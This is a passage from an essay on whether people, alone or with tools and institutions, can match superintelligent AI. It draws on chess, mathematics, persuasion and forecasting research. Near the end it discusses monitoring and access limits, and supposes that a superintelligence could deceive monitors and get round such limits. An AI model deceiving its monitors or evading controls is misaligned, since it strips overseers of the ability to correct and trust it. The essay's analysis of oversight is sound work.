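Deutsch could answer that nobody learns a theory by simulating someone who knows it. People rebuild the theory in their own minds, through the guessing and criticism Popper described. That is a better account of understanding, but on this account computational universality no longer supports the conclusion that humans could have every thought a machine could. A person following a rulebook is universal because the rulebook can contain any program. The brain that has to form the concepts is much less flexible.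 Nobody can erase its contents and load new ones, and it may have built-in ways of dividing up the world that learning can't change.

The claim that human learning can reach every explanation is therefore a separate conjecture about human psychology. The history of science gives it some support. People whose brains evolved for foraging have worked out that apples fall because space-time is curved, one of Deutsch's own examples. Such successes are impressive evidence for the conjecture, but they don't prove it.

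### Thirty-one thousand years for one token

The theorem about universal computers also assumes unlimited time, and people don't have it. Suppose someone tried to do by hand what a language model does to produce one token of text. For each token, a model multiplies each of its active parameters by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, such as Mistral Large 4 (October 2026), that comes to:

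49 billion parameters × 2 operations = 98 billion operations per token

A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, would take about 31,000 years to produce one token and more than 15 million years to produce a 500-token answer. If eight billion people shared the work perfectly, each would do about 12 operations per token. Together they would finish one token in two minutes and the whole answer in about 17 hours.

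In practice, people could not divide the work perfectly, because each layer of the network needs the results of the layer before it. They would spend most of their time passing numbers to each other. If each person made one mistake per thousand operations, the calculation for every token would contain 98 million mistakes. Helping to calculate the answer would not help any of the eight billion people understand it.

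Deutsch says people can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and he accepts that those limits exist. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he conceded that we could not solve many versions of the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. His solution is that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.

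Someone who uses a faster computer to get an answer understands the reasoning only if it is short enough to follow. For the extra speed to count as their own, their thinking would have to run on the faster hardware, which is what many advocates of implants and uploading hope for. Until that exists, the claim that technology can equalize human and machine speed and memory is a forecast about engineering, and universality gives no reason to expect it to come true by any particular date.

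An explanation could also be correct and finite but too long for anyone to take in. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need almost 2,500 years to read the 49 billion 16-bit parameters once. If some truth had no explanation shorter than that, no biological human would understand it, although universality would still hold.

How much this matters depends on how many important truths have no short explanation. People rarely need every detail, because they find concepts that summarize many details. A doctor can explain a fever without tracking each molecule in the patient's body. Deutsch's optimism is justified only if most important truths have reasonably short explanations. Science so far gives some reason to think they do, but scientists may have found the short explanations first.

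### Closed minds and chimpanzees

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that humans can never grasp it. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey is closed to things that people can grasp. McGinn argued that humans are closed to the property that explains consciousness because we observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and neither can give us a concept that connects the two.

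McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that humans cannot grasp, for the same sort of reason that a rat cannot grasp algebra, so Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism does not apply to his view. But his argument assumes that people can form theoretical concepts only by extending what they perceive. Quantum fields give reason to doubt this. Nobody has perceived one, or anything much like one, and physicists proposed the concept because it explained their measurements. McGinn also cannot show us an explanation that is closed to humans, since we could not grasp it. The long failure to explain consciousness is weak evidence of closure, because people have solved many problems that had been open for centuries.

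Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that animals are a poor precedent. A monkey isn't baffled by questions about electrons, because it can't understand them, whereas people can at least state the questions that puzzle them. This is a good reply to McGinn, whose example is a question that people do ask, but it can't rule out questions that nobody is able to ask. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this point in an interview, saying that our intelligence seems general to us because we can't imagine the tasks we can't comprehend.

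Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence is closer to what people fear from AI. In his 2014 book, he notes that some otherwise normal people lack a particular mental ability. People with congenital amusia, for instance, can't recognize a simple tune. He suggests that all humans may likewise lack talents that other minds could have, even minds with no more computing power than a human brain. A mind with such a talent would be organized differently from ours, a difference that Deutsch omits when he lists only speed and memory.

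Chimpanzees illustrate the same possibility, since nobody thinks one would learn algebra even with ten thousand years and a large supply of paper. Deutsch replies that the difference between apes and people can't recur between people and a more advanced mind. In a 2012 essay, he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas as evidence that apes copy useful behavior without ever understanding what it is for. People can create explanations, and he thinks there is no higher form of this ability, so any mind that has it has crossed the only threshold there is.

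The disagreement is about whether there is another threshold above the human one. Deutsch observes that the secret of human thought must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This supports his opponents as well as him, because it shows that a small change in a brain can open up a huge range of new abilities, and if that happened once, it could perhaps happen again. Deutsch has a principled reason for thinking it could not, but that reason depends on the claim that human learning can reach every explanation. The chimpanzee analogy shows that two brains can differ in kind, but it gives no evidence that a gap of that kind exists above human brains.

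### Tasks no person can learn

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that people are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would prove his point. He lists several such tasks. Programs have estimated what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recovered passwords from the sound of typing, and predicted a patient's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina.

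In another of LeCun's examples, a surgeon cuts the nerve fibers that run from each eye to the brain, about a million per eye, and reconnects them in a fixed but random order. Every signal still arrives, but signals from neighboring points in the image no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even in a baby, because the cortex's wiring relies on neighboring points staying together.

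These are limits on what a brain can do by itself, but a person with a computer could unscramble the signals from LeCun's nerve. Neighboring points in most scenes have similar brightness, so a program could compare the signals over time, work out which fibers belong together and put the picture back in order. The programmer would understand exactly how the program worked. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked why it should surprise us if there are thoughts we can't think, since dogs can smell odors that we can't. Similarly, chemists can identify the molecules in those odors and explain how they differ, even though they can't smell them.

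Yampolskiy also quotes Chollet, who notes that people find good short routes in the traveling salesman problem but do badly when asked for the longest route. The simple rule of always going to the farthest city next produces longer routes than they find. Here too, people can understand the rule, although their intuition for the task is poor. All these examples concern skill, while Deutsch's claim is about explanation, and a person may understand how a skill works without having it.

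Yampolskiy's more general test is harder for Deutsch to answer. Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast people learn a task and checking whether they could finish within 120 years, a generous lifespan. If they couldn't, and a fast computer could do it in seconds, he counts the task as one that humans can't learn. Deutsch would expect the same outcome but call it a limit of speed, not an inability to learn. That distinction holds for an ideal thinker, but Yampolskiy's standard is more useful for people who will have to live alongside such machines.

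### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test how much of a machine's superior knowledge people can learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program had still developed internal representations corresponding to many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

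They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a list of numbers *v* that shows how strongly the concept is present in a position. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a *v* that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

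minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small makes most of those numbers zero, which removes irrelevant information. For concepts that a good plan avoids, the researchers reversed the inequality.

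This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two stages. They first checked whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They wanted a student that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, and that improved on new positions after studying examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

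The students in the final test were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

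| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster made the natural move, which brought White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then pulled it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual piece values, but ends up better because the pawn's advance has weakened the defenses around Black's king. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose.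 Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Their combination surprised the grandmaster, but it can be explained in a few sentences.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced on ordinary puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. The filtering is a bigger limitation for the question of whether there are thoughts no human could have. The researchers kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples, which removed many of those hardest to teach. The study therefore can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's knowledge. The discarded 97.6% also don't show that most of that knowledge is beyond people, since many candidates were familiar or applied to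 only one position.

The result does clearly support Deutsch in one case. AlphaZero, which had never learned from people, had ideas that were new to some of the best players in the world, and they picked up several of them from a handful of examples. The players did not become as strong as AlphaZero, whose strength also depends on how many continuations it can search. The preprint notes that people can't acquire this computing capacity by studying AlphaZero's ideas.

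### Proofs that people can check but can't yet follow

Mathematics is a harder test, because AI systems now produce results that no person had found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

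One of the claims concerns the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which is about where a certain function equals zero. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the function has no zeros in a region where nobody had managed to exclude them, though this does not prove the hypothesis itself. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the field's most famous prize.

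OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification.

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer rather than a human reader checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. People still have to confirm that the statement each proof establishes is the one they meant, and four days after the release, nobody had done so for these results.

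Even a valid proof of the right statement may not help people understand why it is true. In September, OpenAI published its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works were therefore studying a different argument.

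Many mathematicians found the October manuscripts very hard to read. A mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had looked up the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describes a worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on results when they don't know how the model reached them.

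*'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, in The Indian Express, reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science that "centres human understanding". Its members had already pledged not to work with commercial AI companies, so the appeal was predictable. But more than two dozen Fields medalists had also signed an open letter warning that AI labs' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

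None of this shows that the ideas are beyond human minds. Bad writing can make a simple idea unreadable, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases. Mathematicians had also had only weeks to study hundreds of papers, and experts can take years to absorb a major human proof. Evidence of a limit on human understanding would require a well-written proof that experts still could not understand after years of trying.

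The closest case so far is OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October OpenAI announced that its model had shown the theory to be mathematically sound, which is half of another famous problem. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied. But according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

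A person who read one line of the Lean version per minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish in a little over eight years. That is within a human lifetime, unlike the 31,000 years for a single token, though the reader might still finish convinced that the theorem was true without being able to say why. The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, and he does not think the obstacle was a lack of some inhuman talent.

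In December, outside researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the machine's proof in one of OpenAI's papers also contained the solution to a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian report based on a New Scientist article, says the problem concerns the minimum size of the logic circuits needed for certain computations. The researchers had to understand the proof well enough to see what else followed from it.

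## Can people with tools, institutions and AI assistants keep up?

The researchers who spotted the extra result in OpenAI's proof had the help of paper, computers, colleagues and decades of published research. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that a superintelligence should be compared with people who have such aids, rather than with people working unaided.

### Otto's notebook

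The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this argument its best-known form in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it. They propose that we should call a process thinking wherever it happens if we would call it thinking inside the head.

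They also discuss the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, so players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits.

Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it is always available, he can consult it easily, and he trusts its contents without checking. A brain implant would be more closely connected, but on this view a tool does not need to be implanted to count as part of the mind.

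Chollet extended the argument to whole societies in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He held that most human intelligence is stored outside our brains, in civilization, and that one person's brain can do little without it. He concluded that a single machine, however clever, could not overtake what billions of people have built up over thousands of years. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly describes writing as a technology that changed the mind. It argues that before writing, people had no way to keep track of their earlier thoughts, so all but the simplest deductions must have been out of reach. Deutsch's universal thinker also relies on such an aid, either a pencil or a computer.

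These arguments are convincing about people, but they don't show that people would keep up, because a machine can use the library too. It may not always need it. AlphaZero learned chess without human games. In 2017 its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any of the knowledge players had gathered over more than two thousand years, and within three days it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go is an unusually easy case, since a program can play millions of practice games against itself. Medicine has no equivalent, so Chollet's argument is stronger there.

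The extended mind is also a less helpful idea when the tool, unlike Otto's notebook, can think. If an AI assistant is part of its user's mind, then the user matches the assistant by definition, and we learn nothing about what the person contributes. Clark and Chalmers's conditions include trusting the tool without question, as Otto does, so the more completely people trust an assistant, the better it meets those conditions and the less they do themselves.

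### Two predictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this line of thought into testable claims. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In a section headed "Human ability is not constrained by biology", they argue that modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They regard AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who are using it.

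"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that people are slow, which is why machines dominate chess, but argues that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system. In many other areas, the paper argues, people are already close to the best possible performance because the remaining error comes from chance.

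One such area was forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, where they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans". They expected this to hold particularly for teams, and especially if the humans had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They did not say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

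### Champion debaters against AI

The best test of persuasion so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

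The human side had a good chance to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

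| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

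No individual human estimate was above the AI average. The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

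In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither group's conversations had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

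These results do not refute the persuasion prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey. They do lose money when they give up part of £1, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Their objection is reasonable, but it makes the prediction very hard to test. A decisive experiment would require persuading people to seriously harm themselves, which few ethics committees would approve.

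The results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They expected speed to hardly matter in persuasion, but speed and volume were the AI's whole advantage. The tie at human pace does fit their view that skilled people are near the limit in quality, although it only shows that the AI systems of 2026 were no better than the debaters at that pace. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test people who used an AI assistant during the conversations, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. A debater who sent messages written by an assistant could presumably have matched the AI, but the assistant would have been doing the persuading.

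### The Metaculus Cup

Forecasting is easier to test, because the outcomes eventually become known. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting bots answer the same 99 questions without seeing each other's answers. The bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero means equal performance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily have been luck. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

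The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

The next landmark was the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that people and bots enter together. Humans took the top two places in the spring, with a bot from the company Preseen in third. During the summer contest, forecasters on the site put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won on September 5, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. It beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between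 them.

The Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than it looks. Its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams. Many of the questions had little to do with geopolitics, such as one about the price of oil and another about a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. Luck also affects the results a lot when there are only fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a forecaster who works with Preseen on the newsletter Telling the Future, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

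The spring comparison fits their wording much better because it used a team of trained people. That team narrowly won. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents and skilled human forecasters statistically indistinguishable on its own questions. So the forecasting prediction has held so far, but most of the gap closed in about a year. A few clear wins by bots over professional teams would refute it.

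People are already slower and more expensive than AI at forecasting. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. People may keep an edge on questions that look years ahead, though nobody has tested this rigorously. They also did better on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts thought the systems were still behind the top human forecasters.

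### How much is left to predict

Astral Codex Ten calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting a good test case for AI in general. If bots level off near the best human forecasters, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If bots keep improving, we should expect the same in other skills. The outcome depends partly on how predictable the future is.

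Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability they gave an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In a 2010 study of American sports, prediction markets improved on constant guesses of 50% by only 0.04, which suggested that chance decided most of what remained. But Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on such guesses by 0.13, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. That leaves about 0.12 between them and perfection, and nobody knows how much of it is chance.

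The same post uses chess to guess how much an ideal AI could improve on the best forecasters. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, an extra pawn would have restored the human side's advantage. Programs can now give up 2.4 pawns. If the best forecasters were as far from perfection as the best chess players, an ideal AI would improve on them only modestly. For events that happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%, it would say 62% on average. Two more cautious comparisons gave 54% and 56%. These are rough guesses that rely, as the post acknowledges, on napkin math, but they suggest that even a clear machine lead might be small on any one question.

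A machine with a small advantage can still win a contest if it uses that advantage often enough. Bots can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That advantage, too, came largely from speed. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, its author wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks good judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it as a substitute for research that would take too long. In half an hour, an AI agent can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents.

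Narayanan has continued to defend the framework as a whole. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called it correct and useful unless some discontinuity intervenes. He spoke after Hackenburg and colleagues had first posted their results but before a bot won the Cup. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he says that bottlenecks between what AI can do and its effects on society will spread those effects over decades. Both statements concern how quickly AI will change the world, so trained people could still fall behind at forecasting even if he is right.

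### When a person improves on a machine

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the fairest comparison is between a machine alone and a machine working with a person. A standard result about combining estimates shows when the person helps. Suppose both estimate the same quantity, neither is biased, and their errors have typical sizes σ_machine and σ_human. Adding the person's estimate, with the best possible weight, improves on the machine's estimate if

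ρ < σ_machine / σ_human

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In other words, people can help a more accurate machine if they make sufficiently different mistakes.

If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's and unrelated to them, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the person one fifth of the weight and has an average squared error 20% smaller than the machine's alone. If the person's errors are ten times as large, the best weight and the improvement are both about 1%. Giving the person too much weight can make the combined estimate worse than the machine's. In the first case, weighting the two equally makes the average squared error 25% larger.

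Experiments with earlier AI systems followed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), analyzed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people who knew birds seem to have known when to overrule the AI, while those judging reviews often overruled it when it was right. Teams did relatively well at creating content, such as text, and badly at making decisions. The AI systems are long out of date, so the averages are weak evidence about current teams, but people who can't tell when the AI is right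 still lose accuracy by overruling it.

Chess shows what can happen to a human-machine partnership as the machine improves. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the programs canceled his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the programs, and many people took the result as a sign that people working with machines would stay stronger than machines alone.

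That advantage disappeared as programs improved. They made fewer mistakes that a person could catch, and a person who overruled them was increasingly likely to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the program, but they regard chess as an exception. Forecasting may be at an earlier stage of the same process, since the human partner still seems to help. Telling the Future notes that AI agents sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional whose views help him improve his own.

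### Managing the machines

People might keep up by directing the work instead of doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human jobs to consist increasingly of specifying what AI systems should do and checking their work. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), give some evidence that such people are still needed. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes an August post about two case studies titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are very few, though, and the original authors may have preferred their own approaches. The word "yet" also matters, because developers have since released stronger models.

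Even when people's judgment is still better, waiting for it slows the team down. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a similar problem in computing in 1967. If a machine takes over a share *p* of a job and does it *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If an AI does 90% of the work a thousand times as fast as a person, the whole job gets only about 9.9 times faster, because the person still needs as long as before for the remaining 10%. For the two together to work a hundred times as fast as a person alone, the person has to hand over at least 99% of the work. The software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* faced the same pressure when it let more code changes skip human review.

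Hyperdimensional imagines that everyone will run something like a company of AI workers, with ten employees at first, then a hundred, then a thousand. People could stay in charge this way without equalling the AIs at every job, as chief executives do with their staff, but they couldn't read most of what a thousand workers produced. If each worker wrote a 500-word report every day, an executive who read 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000 of the 500,000 words, less than a quarter. Another AI system would probably have to choose which reports the executive read. The essay also expects that these systems may interact in ways we don't understand in detail.

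Institutions can control AI systems without reviewing everything they do. Narayanan and Kapoor list audits, monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, limits on what each system may access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They reject having a person approve every action, because either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the supervised system loses to a less safe competitor. These controls are the best argument that people could hold their own against systems that outperform them, much as a bank can restrain a trader who understands the market better than its directors do. They work only while the system can't deceive the monitors or get around the limits, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at both than a trader. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that control is easier if AI systems never become much more capable than people with AI assistance,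 so their optimism about control depends partly on the predictions above.

### Could humanity as a whole match it?

No single person could build an airliner from scratch, but large organizations do it routinely. So a machine might be more capable than any individual and still less capable than humanity working through its universities, companies and governments.

In 1999, Kasparov played one game of chess over the internet against the rest of the world, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to discuss each move, with advice from several strong young players, and then voted. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but it was slow and still lost to one exceptional player.

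In forecasting, too, pooling opinions helps a great deal, but a small team of very good forecasters does better than a large crowd. Astral Codex Ten puts forecasters on a rough scale where the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100. A large crowd's combined forecast scores 25, a professional 35, and the best team in the world 40 to 50.

The mathematics of averaging helps explain why size stops mattering. If *n* people make equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the average squared error of their combined estimate is

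σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

where σ² is the average squared error of one person. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people reduce it to about 21% of its original size. Eight billion people reduce it only to 20%, because they can't average away the mistakes they share. Adding weaker members can make the result worse. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of bots, groups of two to ten did about equally well, but groups of thirty or more did clearly worse.

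Adding people helps more when they can divide the work, as in searching for a drug among millions of molecules. The main difficulty is then coordination, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of people, as it does with the parts of a growing brain. A team of a thousand has 499,500 pairs of people who might need to talk. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the new people have to learn what the others know. Large organizations avoid most of these conversations by having managers pass information up and down. If every manager led ten people, eight billion people would need about ten levels. If managers at each level passed on 90% of the important information they received, about 35% would reach the top.

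Markets and science partly avoid this problem. Millions of buyers can learn from the price of copper that it is scarce without anyone having to explain why, and people can use a published theorem without ever meeting its author. These institutions are the strongest reason to think humanity could match a system that no individual can, especially in its range of abilities. But science can take decades to settle a question, and legislatures often take years to pass a law.

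If a superintelligence only has to exceed the best individuals, humanity as a whole could probably match the first such systems on many large projects, provided that there were few of them and they ran at roughly human speed. Aguirre's stricter definition rules this out. Under the looser definition, humanity could keep up only until somebody ran enough copies to form an organization of comparable size. Those copies would also have to coordinate, but they could share what they learned directly instead of passing it through layers of management.

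## How much smarter can biology make people?

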